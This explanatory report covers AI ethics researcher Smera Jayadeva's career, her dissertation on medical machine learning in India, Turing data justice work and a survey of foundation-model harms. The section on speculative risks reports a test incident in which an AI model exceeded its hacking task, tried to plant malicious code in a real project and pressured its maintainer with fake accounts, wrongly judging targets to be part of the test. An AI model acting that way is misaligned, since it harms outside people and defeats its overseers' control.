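# Smera Jayadeva: career and work on AI ethics at the Alan Turing Institute

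## Education, arrival at the Alan Turing Institute and present role

Smera Jayadeva is a researcher in ethics and responsible innovation at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). She works in its Public Policy Programme, which helps governments use data science and AI, and she is a visiting researcher at Queen Mary University of London. Researchers in her field, AI ethics, study how AI systems affect people and what the organisations that build or buy those systems owe the people affected. Responsible innovation, the practical side of the field, means getting project teams to think about those effects while they can still change the design.

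Jayadeva wrote her master's dissertation on machine learning in Indian medicine. Since then she and her Turing colleagues have written about data justice, which studies how collecting and using data affects power, equality and people's rights, and what fair treatment would require. They have also written about foundation models, the large AI models behind chatbots, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses, and produced workbooks on AI ethics for civil servants. The entry *Smera Jayadeva* in an online index of computing authors credits her with at least eight papers between 2022 and 2024.

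### Education

Before working on AI ethics, Jayadeva took the International Master in Security, Intelligence and Strategic Studies. The University of Glasgow runs the degree jointly with partners including Dublin City University and Charles University in Prague, and students move between the universities.

Jayadeva wrote her dissertation, *Systems in the subcontinent* (2021), in English for the Department of Security Studies at Charles University. It covers the ethics of medical machine learning in India. Machine learning is a kind of AI in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Jivanta Schottli supervised the dissertation, and Federica Prina reviewed it as the opponent, an examiner who is not involved in the supervision. Jayadeva defended it on 15 September 2021 and received the top grade, "výborně" (excellent).

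Jayadeva's thesis on medical software suited a security department because she framed the problem partly as one of "lethal biases", errors that could kill patients and would follow existing divisions of class, caste, sex, religion or region. Security students study who is exposed to danger, and why, in many other settings. Her public biographies mention no earlier degree or job.

### Arrival at the Turing

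The Alan Turing Institute set up its Public Policy Programme in May 2018, about three years before Jayadeva finished her degree. The programme aims to give governments the research and practical tools they need to use data and AI well for the public's benefit. Public funds pay for all of its research. Its staff work alongside policymakers because they believe governments will get the benefits of AI only if they put ethics and safety first.

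The programme included a group called the Ethics Theme. *Research Associate, Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures*, a job advertisement from the end of 2021, describes three projects the group had under way. The Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reposted the advertisement for its members. The first project was a framework for assessing the impact of algorithms, with a focus on international human rights. The second dealt with children's rights and AI. The third was on data justice, and was to produce a long literature review and three guides, for policymakers, developers and citizens. The Turing wanted several full-time postdoctoral researchers, who would each concentrate on one project and help with the others when needed. Applications closed on 12 December 2021.

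Jayadeva joined this group, but no public source gives the date. In *AI and U*, an undated interview for young readers, the interviewer introduces her as a research assistant working on "Data Justice and Global Ethical Futures", the same label as in the job advertisement. The shared label places her in the team, but the advertised posts were postdoctoral and she had defended a master's dissertation three months before the deadline, so she may not have been hired in that round. She talks about ChatGPT in the interview, so she was still a research assistant at some point after OpenAI released it in November 2022.

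*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), the Alan Turing Institute's interim report of November 2021 on its data justice project, lists the project's advisory board and its twelve partner organisations around the world but none of the Turing's own staff, so Jayadeva's absence from it does not show whether she had joined by then. The earliest dated Turing work with her name on it is the full literature review of April 2022, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* by Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), where she is the eleventh of twelve authors.

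Even that does not prove she was on the staff by April. Thompson Chengeta, another of the twelve authors, had been on the project's outside advisory board five months earlier, while holding a research fellowship on drone violence and AI ethics. The team evidently included co-authors whom the institute did not employ. The first dated document that clearly places Jayadeva at the Turing is a report of an event on 2 November 2023, where she represented one of the institute's teams.

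She most likely arrived between the autumn of 2021 and the spring of 2022. Her later title connects her to the data justice work that produced the review. But both ends of that range are uncertain, because people can start jobs before they defend their dissertations and co-write reports before they join the publisher.

### Colleagues and joint authorship

Five colleagues are often credited alongside Jayadeva. David Leslie, the Turing's director of ethics and responsible innovation research and a professor at Queen Mary, is the first author of the data justice review and leads the public-sector training programme on which she works. Antonella Perini, a research associate who studies the social effects and governance of AI, has worked with her on the review, the programme and a 2024 paper about foundation models.

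That paper is *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell et al., 2024), and its twelve authors include all five of these colleagues. One of the five, Ann Borda, is an ethics fellow with a background in citizen science and digital health who also co-leads the training programme. Mhairi Aitken, a senior ethics fellow, wrote both this paper and the data justice review with Jayadeva and the others. Aitken leads the institute's research on children and AI, according to SXSW London's *Dr Mhairi Aitken*.

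So did Michael Katell, an ethics fellow in the Public Policy Programme, whose interests are the closest to her dissertation topic. *Mike Katell*, a conference biography from the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA), lists his work on data justice and a project on the equity issues that AI-supported medical technologies raise.

Much of Jayadeva's work is co-authored. Her name on a twelve-author paper shows what subject she was working on and with whom. The 2024 paper also lists her employer, the Turing, as her affiliation. Leslie and colleagues state that their review reflects its authors' personal opinions, not those of the bodies that commissioned it, so a reader can fairly assume that Jayadeva was willing, at least formally, to stand behind the text.

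It is unclear which ideas in the 2022 review were Jayadeva's. The review runs to well over a hundred pages and covers seven themes, but its contents pages do not list who wrote each chapter. The order of names doesn't settle the question, because some fields list authors by contribution and others put the senior person last. Leslie is first on the 2022 review and last on the 2024 paper, so the two probably follow different rules. Jayadeva's place as eleventh of twelve might mean that she did little, that she joined late and did a lot, or simply that she was junior.

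The arguments in these papers therefore belong to the group. Only the dissertation, her answers in the interview, and a couple of remarks that others wrote down at a public event in 2023 can be attributed to her alone.

### The public-sector programme

That event launched the AI Ethics and Governance in Practice programme, the part of the Turing's work where Jayadeva is most visible. The programme's origins predate her time there. In *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice Programme*, Leslie (2024) traces them to fieldwork with the Ministry of Justice. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public body, funded this fieldwork in 2018. Leslie turned the results into guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. The government published it in June 2019 as part of its guide to using AI, more than two years before Jayadeva defended her dissertation.

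In 2021 the government's National AI Strategy made it a priority to expand that guidance. The Turing team responded with eight workbooks, which they designed and tried out with civil servants. Between 2021 and 2023 they updated the original text and built a training course around it. Jayadeva seems to have arrived at about the time this second phase began.

The launch took place at Queen Mary University of London on Thursday 2 November 2023, in the last session of a day of talks. The university's *AI at a Turning Point*, the organisers' report of the day, states that they deliberately chose a date during the British government's international AI Safety Summit, held on 1 and 2 November. The summit aimed to make "frontier AI", the most advanced models, safe. The organisers wanted a broader conversation about how people and communities could benefit from AI in the social and political conditions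 they live in. Earlier sessions covered children's rights, global data justice and generative AI.

Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, and Helen Margetts of the University of Oxford and the Turing opened the launch session with keynotes. Clement-Jones welcomed the level of practical detail in the new material. Margetts recalled that in 2018 the government had trouble acquiring technical expertise and wanted a framework for responsible innovation. Leslie then chaired a panel with people from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Local Government Association. Jayadeva represented the project team on the panel, along with Perini and the team's graphic designer, Conor Rigby.

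The three of them explained how the team had made the workbooks. Rigby talked about turning concepts into pictures, and Perini about the bodies that had tested drafts, including the Ministry of Justice and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Jayadeva said that feedback from participants in the test workshops was central to the design of the programme. She added that the participants worked for public bodies but would also feel the effects if the public sector chose to use AI, so they could answer some of the exercises from their own lives.

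This is a good point, though slightly generous. Civil servants also pay tax and see doctors, but it is less clear whether a room of them knows much about the lives of the people most exposed to automated decisions. At the same session, Cami Rincón of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a former member of the Turing team, acknowledged that talk of engaging stakeholders often falls short in practice. Jayadeva may well have said more on this than the organisers recorded, since they give her only two sentences.

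On slides dated July 2024, which he presented to the Asian Development Bank, Leslie named a project team of four: himself, Borda, Perini and Jayadeva. He credited Rincón and Morgan Briggs as previous contributors and Rigby with the graphics. Jayadeva's share of the work is less clear than that of the other three team members. On the programme's website, the Alan Turing Institute says that Leslie is responsible for strategy and the main partnerships, Borda for getting the material into use across the public sector, and Perini for leading the trials with outside partners. It describes Jayadeva's work more generally, saying that she studies how data and technology affect power, culture and policy, and has dealt with central and local government, industry, the media and charities.

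### Present post

In August 2026, the same website listed her as Researcher in Ethics and Responsible Research Innovation within the Public Policy Programme. She had therefore moved up from research assistant, though neither the institute nor the interview says when. The website also lists her as a visiting researcher at the Digital Environment Research Institute, part of Queen Mary. Aitken and Katell are both visiting senior lecturers there, and Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary. Her visiting post looks more like part of an ongoing link between the Turing's ethics team and Queen Mary than a separate second job.

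No newer title for her has appeared, but the August 2026 one may be out of date, because institutions often leave staff pages online after the facts have changed, and the Turing has been reorganising since 2025. In October 2026 it advertised for a scientist to work on language models. The advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, describes the institute as a centre for science and innovation. It lists the "key strategic mission areas" as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI, and does not include public policy among them.

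There is a second hint in the institute's online research repository. Margetts, who had spoken at the launch about the programme's early days, has an entry there titled *Helen Margetts*, which by June 2026 listed her public policy affiliation as a past one. She could have left for her own reasons, and an advertisement for a language-model scientist wouldn't be expected to list all of the institute's work. Together, the entry and the advertisement make it doubtful that the Public Policy Programme still has the standing it had in 2023. They do not show that it has closed, and they have no bearing on whether Jayadeva still works there.

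The institute seems more stable than it was. Times Higher Education reported on 30 November 2026 that an academic review had found it on the right trajectory after a turbulent period (*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*, 2026).

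## Medical machine learning in India and data justice

Companies were trying out medical AI in India well before Jayadeva defended her dissertation, *Systems in the subcontinent*. The think tank Chatham House, using figures from 2017 and 2018, described a Bangalore start-up that used machine learning to detect breast cancer early and another that looked for retinal abnormalities. Investors had put about $150 million into Indian AI start-ups since 2012, roughly half of it in 2017.

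### The argument of the dissertation

Jayadeva begins the abstract with the poor infrastructure and long delays of Indian healthcare. She thinks machine learning could transform the healthcare system, but could also "mechanise and automate social divergence", because it would enter a society with long-standing hierarchies, including caste. Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, and Dalits, who are at the bottom, still face discrimination.

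Medical models learn from the records of past patients. If clinics saw few Dalit women, or recorded less about these patients, a model has less to learn from and will probably make more mistakes when assessing Dalit women, even if nobody intended this. Jayadeva concludes that bias in such systems reveals more about social hierarchy than about the technology. If she is right, rebalancing the data improves one tool but does not change the hierarchy that caused the bias.

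Jayadeva's two themes are "lethal biases" and data privacy. Privacy matters here because a medical model needs many patients' records, and a patient with no other clinic to go to can hardly refuse to hand them over. She adds that technology affects the balance of power between "human and nonhuman actants". Sociologists use "actant" for anything, whether a person or a machine, that influences what happens.

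To reduce the risk, she proposes an ethics of design and an ethics of use in her dissertation. The first covers the builders' choices, such as whose records to train on, and the second covers what hospitals and health workers do with the finished tool. She does not argue for keeping machine learning out of Indian medicine. She focuses on the "subaltern", a term historians of South Asia use for people shut out of power.

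Ananthu and Sulfath (2022) present evidence relevant to this argument in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice (ADJRP) India Report*. They interviewed about a dozen people for the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian organisation that works to get poor communities online. One, a developer, had worked with an institute that built an app for weighing newborn babies. Low birth weight is an early sign that a baby needs care, but several sets of records listed almost every baby at exactly 2.5 kilograms, the minimum healthy weight. The app turned a health worker's smartphone video into a 3D model of the baby to estimate its weight.

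The app then had problems in the villages. Homes there were darker than the hospitals where a developer would normally collect training data. Some villages are also segregated by caste, and if the health worker did not visit the lower-caste part, the app was no use to the babies there.

A tuberculosis tool detected the disease in samples with high precision, but India's tuberculosis care was failing elsewhere. Patients needed money and food to get through the treatment. A government scheme paid them 500 rupees (about $6.50) towards food, but many homeless patients could not claim it because they had neither a bank account nor an ID number for the scheme.

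The problem with dark rooms is one of engineering, and better training data might well fix it. The other failures support Jayadeva's view, since even a flawless model would have failed the same people. They also suggest that the ethics of use matters at least as much as the ethics of design. But the evidence is limited to a few people's accounts, with no error rates by caste, and everyone Ananthu and Sulfath interviewed had at least a bachelor's degree. It also dates from early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

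In the same interviews, a researcher from the Bengali Muslim community in the north-eastern state of Assam described a larger example from outside medicine, the state's citizenship register. Applicants had to prove descent from someone on a 1951 register or a 1966 voters' list. The researcher explained that software compared family trees, which could include hundreds of cousins and nephews, and rejected people whose relatives had spelled a name or address differently. Many of these families lived on river islands where, the researcher said, the literacy rate was below 10%. The 1951 register had covered those islands only partly, and people were excluded because of this gap. The final list left out 1.9 million people. Ananthu and Sulfath do not say how many of them were excluded because of the software.

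### The data justice project

At the Turing, Jayadeva's work widened from medicine in India to data in general. The International Centre of Expertise in Montréal and a working group of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) had commissioned the project Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice, and the Turing carried out the research. Fourteen countries and the European Union founded GPAI in 2020 to connect AI theory with practice. On the project's website, Advancing Data Justice, the team invited individuals and campaign groups to contribute through an online platform.

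Data justice was then less than a decade old as a field. Earlier work on data ethics had dealt mainly with privacy, security and individual rights, and tended to look for technical fixes. In 2017 the scholar Linnet Taylor defined data justice as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented, and treated" because of the digital data they produce. In the literature review, the Alan Turing Institute team accept this as progress but argue that the field's first scholars relied too heavily on Western ideas. They also think a focus on surveillance and the data economy could hide older causes of injustice, such as colonial rule.

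More than 40 organisations applied to be partners, and the team chose twelve. Two were in Uganda, and there was one each in Cameroon, Kenya, India, Pakistan, China, New Zealand, Chile, Bolivia and Brazil. The twelfth, EngageMedia, covered Indonesia and the Philippines. The partners tested draft materials with policymakers, developers and affected people and reported what they thought. Ananthu and Sulfath's report was the Indian contribution.

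Jayadeva is a co-author of three of the project's publications, all from 2022. One is the literature review. Another is *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), the guide for developers, where she is listed ninth of ten authors. The third is *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022), where she is listed fourth of ten. It collects cases from around the world, some about harm and others about people who organised against it.

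One Indian case in the collection, the national identity database Aadhaar, involves both themes of her dissertation. The government introduced Aadhaar, which covered about 89% of the population, to prevent welfare fraud. People who depended on subsidised food had to link their ration cards to it. Some walked long distances to register and had to come back when the computers failed. One person had to reapply because the system would not accept a three-digit age. Leslie and colleagues also cite reports of deaths from starvation after Aadhaar replaced other forms of ID. An anonymous group on WhatsApp compromised people's privacy by selling access to the database for less than £6. Ananthu and Sulfath learned from a homeless shelter that patients in Delhi needed an ID such as Aadhaar even to get into hospital.

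### The six pillars and a land registry

All three publications are organised around six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. The pillars are headings for questions. They are not offered as a definition of data justice, because the publications treat its meaning as dependent on where people are and what has happened to them.

Bhoomi, another Indian case, is a digital register of land rights, tenancies and crops in the state of Karnataka. The revenue department first developed it for taxation, and the public can consult it online or at kiosks. Official records often omit Dalits' long-standing claims to land there. Dalits and others have been evicted en masse from urban slums that were attractive for redevelopment, and according to Leslie and colleagues, the register made it harder for residents to press rival claims.

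| Pillar | What it means | In the Bhoomi case |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Find out who controls data and who gains from it, then challenge harmful imbalances | Property developers reportedly use the register extensively; Dalit residents have little influence over it |
| Equity | Ask before collecting any data whether the project should go ahead, and deal with the causes of injustice | A more accurate copy of the official records would still favour people with papers |
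| Access | Share the benefits of data fairly, starting from people's material circumstances | Anyone may look up a plot, but people with computer skills and social standing gain the most |
| Identity | Question the categories that data impose on people, and notice whom they leave out | A Dalit family with an old claim may not appear as a landholder at all |
| Participation | Let affected people help decide what a data project is for, or refuse to join it | The authors do not apply this pillar to the case; one could ask whether Dalits had any say in what counted as proof |
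| Knowledge | Respect local and lived knowledge alongside technical expertise | Neighbours may know whose land it is, but the database has no easy way to record that |

The equity pillar matters most here, because a conventional audit would look for wrong entries, and Bhoomi could pass it while Dalits went on losing land. But Leslie and colleagues weaken their case by not giving the number of evictions or comparing the register with the paper records it replaced. Those records probably left out many of the same claims, so critics may be blaming the database for some harm that the older system caused.

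### The case for deploying imperfect tools

India has an acute shortage of doctors, so people who want to deploy medical AI now can fairly argue that, for many patients, the alternative to a flawed tool is no examination at all. With the baby-weighing app, for example, a rough estimate from a phone is more useful than records that list every baby at 2.5 kg, and underweight babies would go unnoticed while a team waited for the app to work in every village.

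Abhishek Singh, who then ran the Indian government's National e-Governance Division, made a similar argument when Ananthu and Sulfath asked him about exclusion by AI systems, such as one in Telangana that builds a profile of every citizen. He compared such systems to highways, where people die and governments respond with seat belts and speed limits but keep the road open. He thought officials should likewise build support around an AI system that excludes some people rather than scrap it.

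This argument is serious, but the comparison has a weak point. Singh's method depends on noticing the accidents, and officials who can count road deaths often cannot count the people a health system has missed. Ananthu and Sulfath describe how official surveys count residents by address, so homeless people are left out of the statistics and then out of the welfare schemes, and their needs become harder to see. Another official, in charge of health in Andhra Pradesh, suggested an independent data ombudsman, which would at least give people somewhere to complain.

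In Response-ability.tech's *An interview with Radhika Radhakrishnan*, Radhakrishnan describes a year of fieldwork in southern India on diagnostic AI for poor patients with little access to care. Technology companies from richer countries built the systems with Indian healthcare providers, who supplied patients' records as training data. She saw India serving as a testing ground. The shortage of doctors makes an imperfect tool worth having, but patients bear the risk when it is wrong because they have no second opinion.

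India may also lack adequate medical data for reliable AI. *Ignorance by Design*, a paper on Indian health policy, argues that policymakers have moved on to how to govern the data without first asking whether it is adequate. In a doctoral thesis, Thakkar (2024) found that the quality of public health data is a growing problem for AI in India.

On balance, there is a strong case for deploying a tool like the weighing app, because a health worker can check a doubtful result on a scale and a false alarm does little harm. The case is much weaker for a system that decides who gets treatment. Jayadeva's abstract does not rule out tools like the app.

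### Whether data justice can guide a developer

A developer could agree with all six pillars and still not know what to change. Leslie and colleagues report in an annex to the guide that several of the project's partners had similar doubts. Partners in Uganda, Chile and South-East Asia found some of the material academic and dense. The New Zealand partner's respondents thought the pillars overgeneralised about whole populations. Others pointed out that developers may have to compromise because of the market. In India, most interviewees found the full set of questions overwhelming, so Ananthu and Sulfath had to write a shorter one. A developer of speech recognition for farmers, whose project left out the languages of the north-east, told them that tight budgets left little room to redesign anything or raise social concerns.

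Leslie and colleagues reply that the breadth is deliberate. Justice means different things in different places, so they want developers to use the pillars for reflection and do not expect every question to have a ready answer. They also accept part of the criticism and simplified the language in later drafts. For concrete examples, they point to the collection of cases.

The guide makes the pillars practical by applying each one to the design, development and deployment of a system. Under equity, for example, developers check whether their data portray a marginalised group mainly through its disadvantages. Under power, they check whether users can challenge the system once it is running. Leslie and colleagues also add a second set of principles that are closer to ordinary engineering: safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and data quality and protection.

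The authors tell teams to ask, before building anything, whether technology is the right answer to the problem. In India, a team that had asked tuberculosis patients this question might have learned that they needed food and money more than a better test.

The guide is less helpful when the pillars conflict. Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to record patients' caste. Nobody can easily check whether a diagnostic model fails Dalits more often without that data, but collecting it attaches a label to patients that they may not want and stores it in a database that could leak. Under the identity pillar, Leslie and colleagues warn against both imposing categories and erasing them. They would have the developer consult the people affected, which is sensible, but patients may disagree with each other and the developer would still have to choose.

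The guide also has little on what should happen after a system has harmed someone. EngageMedia asked for ways to hold people responsible and to get a remedy, and the team conceded that its work "could do more" here.

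## Present harms and catastrophic risk from foundation models

After the data justice guides, the Turing team turned to foundation models. At a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, with Jayadeva as tenth author, published a survey of the harms these models cause. They review other people's research, but they also make the political argument that governments had become preoccupied with catastrophic risk and were neglecting harms that had already begun. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction.

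### How the authors sorted the harms

The researchers began with eight papers on algorithmic harm, then followed up the works these cited and the works that cited them, which gave them 64 articles. They also searched five academic databases for papers that mentioned large language models or similar terms together with words such as "risk", "harm" or "ethic". This search found 114 papers, 11 of which they already had, for a total of 167.

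Three researchers then grouped keywords from the abstracts into 14 categories, which the whole team refined. They also noted the level of each harm. Individual harms affect a person's health, money, dignity or rights. Social harms affect groups, trust between people, or institutions such as elections. Biospheric harms affect ecosystems, the planet, and the people who suffer when their surroundings deteriorate. The table gives the number of papers for each category and level, and one paper can count several times.

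| Category of harm | Individual | Social | Biospheric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and societal prejudices | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Unreliable performance | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity | 37 | 27 | 0 |
| Privacy | 28 | 21 | 0 |
| Systemic social and economic harm, such as effects on jobs | 18 | 24 | 1 |
| Legal violations, such as breaches of copyright | 17 | 17 | 0 |
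| Environmental effects | 8 | 8 | 19 |
| Misuse, such as illegitimate surveillance | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Lock-in and opacity | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Overdependency on chatbots and similar systems | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Data harms, such as toxic training data | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Value misalignment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Extreme or catastrophic harm | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The 19 biospheric papers on misuse may be a slip. Only two of the misuse papers concern biology, and the figure repeats the one in the row above.)

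These numbers measure how much researchers wrote about each harm up to 2023, not how many people it had affected. Bias in a chatbot is easy to study because anyone can type in prompts and compare the answers, which may partly explain its lead. The stated limitations include that many of the papers were preprints and that all were in English.

The low count for catastrophe needs the most careful interpretation, because the database search left out books, reports and opinion pieces, where people who worry about catastrophic risk have done much of their writing. The categories also split up the subject, so the last row contains only what the other categories leave out. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might lead to extinction. People might misuse it, for example to make biological weapons, or AI systems might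 pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The Turing team puts biological misuse under "misuse", and its "value misalignment" category covers chatbots whose answers clash with the user's norms.

### One harm at three levels

Mining is the clearest example of how the levels connect. The supercomputers that train foundation models need rare earth elements and other metals. At the individual level, mining these can damage miners' health. At the social level, a mine can break up the community around it. The communities harmed are mostly in poorer countries, while most of the profit goes to the companies that own the models. At the biospheric level, mining and the energy use that follows it damage ecosystems and add to carbon emissions. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add that once a society depends on AI, it may no longer be able to change the supply chain, so the damage would keep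 accumulating.

A safety test of the finished model would miss all of this, which is a strong argument for looking at three levels. But that argument doesn't show how large the problem is. Rare earths also go into electric motors and wind turbines, and the paper doesn't estimate AI's share. One of its few environmental figures is for BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose training emitted about as much carbon as a transatlantic flight. That is not much for one model, so the concern depends on how quickly the totals grow.

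They make a similar point about how biased images accumulate. One insulting picture offends one person, but millions could entrench a prejudice about a whole community. A regulator who handles complaints one at a time would probably never see this larger effect.

### The claim about governance

The authors complain of a "visibility gap" between the harms that researchers have documented and the "speculative" risks that governments discuss. They accept that the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries' talks on advanced AI, were valuable opportunities to bring countries together. But they think narrow technical ideas of safety dominated the discussions, which gave priority to global catastrophe.

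They single out a statement of May 2023, signed by many prominent people in AI, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They call the research behind such claims "scant and broadly disputed". As in the data justice argument, they blame the summits' narrow agenda on private interests, geopolitics and unequal power, since the marginalised groups that AI harms most have little say in governing it.

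The paper supports only half of this claim. Its count of academic papers shows that researchers wrote little about catastrophe. It does not count summit sessions, laws or budgets, and it acknowledges that non-academic sources were outside the study. Its account of what governments were doing therefore rests on assertions in the paper and by the critics it cites.

### The case for putting catastrophic risk first

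People on the other side argue that AI is progressing so fast that a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have little time left to write rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up, according to the institute's list of its work. If AI systems can also do the research that produces better AI, progress could accelerate further. The AI company Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed that threshold already.

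*Big bang, low bar* makes a separate argument, based on the size of the stakes, against a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. As its title suggests, the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Even if the true chance were a hundredth of that, the expected loss among eight billion people would be four million lives.

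The Turing team objects to the claim that the benefits of foundation models outweigh the harms, because harms spread across society and the planet are too hard to measure. The objection is stronger for the probability of extinction, which nobody can check against past cases. This is a good reason to ignore the exact figure of four million, but a weak reason to treat the chance of extinction as zero.

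The third worry is whether current safeguards are adequate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the safeguards or the models' training. If they are right, the risk will rise as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards improve too.

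### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument, in which critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. It supposedly does this by attracting investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, letting companies frame that debate around the future, and leading politicians to legislate for the future too. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the causal links are missing. For instance, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and some of the money could go towards reducing present harms. They are not neutral, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, but I can't see that this affects the logic.

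Hoes and Gilardi tested the argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People in every group thought the immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

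In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. That goes too far, because the Turing team's claim was about institutions, and five headlines can't show what happens to ministers' time or research budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that cites both papers, correctly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

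UK AISI's list of its work from early 2024 to October 2026 offers a rough check. The government launched the institute at the time of the summit that the Turing team criticised. It has since worked on several present harms, including AI-generated child abuse material, fraud and chatbots that might misinform voters, but no title on the list is about discrimination or AI's environmental costs. Attention to catastrophe evidently did not prevent work on some present harms, mostly those that also look like security problems. Other public bodies deal with discrimination, so the gap may reflect a division of labour, but it fits the Turing team's complaint better than the survey experiments do.

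### How speculative the larger risks are

The Turing team defines its last category as "speculative" harm that is far-reaching or irreversible. The events of 2026 make this definition awkward, because a harm that someone has observed is no longer speculative, so evidence can hardly support the category.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a July test of hacking skills in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs.

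Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) likewise described patterns across the industry.

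None of this was close to a catastrophe. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some safety filters. These conditions were unusual, so the nine runs are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour. But they are a small-scale example of a model acting against people outside its task, which is one step in the argument about AI systems that escape human control. The later steps, in which a system becomes far more capable than people and resists every attempt to stop it, remain conjecture.

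The Turing team could rightly reply that its typology already covers the incident, under cybersecurity or unpredictable behaviour. This suggests that the boundary between present harm and catastrophic risk was never as firm as the phrase "visibility gap" implies. The team also acknowledged in 2024 that its arguments might lose relevance in a fast-moving field.

### Whether the same rules can serve both

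Some rules could clearly address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Jurkovic and colleagues had to work from Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Although it made no redactions, auditors looking for racial bias or sabotage would want access that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Fifteen papers in the Turing team's survey raise concerns about opacity or lock-in, so there is common ground on this issue.

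Other rules would help with only one kind of harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised around three threats: models that act against their developers' intentions, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the report, notes that the list is not exhaustive. A law requiring such reports from every developer would not help a job applicant rejected by biased software, or a miner. For those harms, the Turing team looks at the setting in which people build and use a system, which an impact assessment can examine.

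Restricting access to the most powerful models could reduce one danger while adding to another. Limiting them to a few vetted companies might make it harder for someone to build a biological weapon, but it would also strengthen the small group of profit-driven firms that, according to Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, already control the data, computing power and skills everyone else depends on.

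## Guidance for public bodies and the assessment of AI's impacts

Most public bodies build or buy AI systems for narrow jobs, such as sorting visa applications by risk of fraud or predicting which roads will need repairs, and do not build foundation models. The AI Ethics and Governance in Practice programme, which Jayadeva helped to launch in 2023, trains civil servants to examine these narrower systems where people will use them. She is the fifth-named author of at least four of its eight workbooks. Their author lists have nine to thirteen names and do not show who wrote what.

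### The workbooks and their users

The workbooks turn the government's 2019 guidance on AI ethics and safety into a course with workshops. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), the introductory workbook, is mainly for civil servants, both the "AI Ethics Champions" who run workshops in their own organisations and the colleagues who attend. The champions' copies add instructions and discussion points. Anyone else can use the material free of charge.

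In the first workshop, groups draw what they think AI is and mark on a chart how they feel about it. They then work out what personal data a public system might use, including data about themselves. This exercise fits Jayadeva's comment at the launch that participants could answer some questions from their own lives. At the end, the groups return to the drawing to see whether they have changed their minds.

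In the later workbooks, participants practise one ethical principle at a time on an invented case from a public service. The sixth, *AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2024), defines a safe system as one that performs well and is reliable, robust and secure. This is a much narrower concern than the catastrophic risk that governments discussed at the 2023 summit.

### The Process-Based Governance Framework

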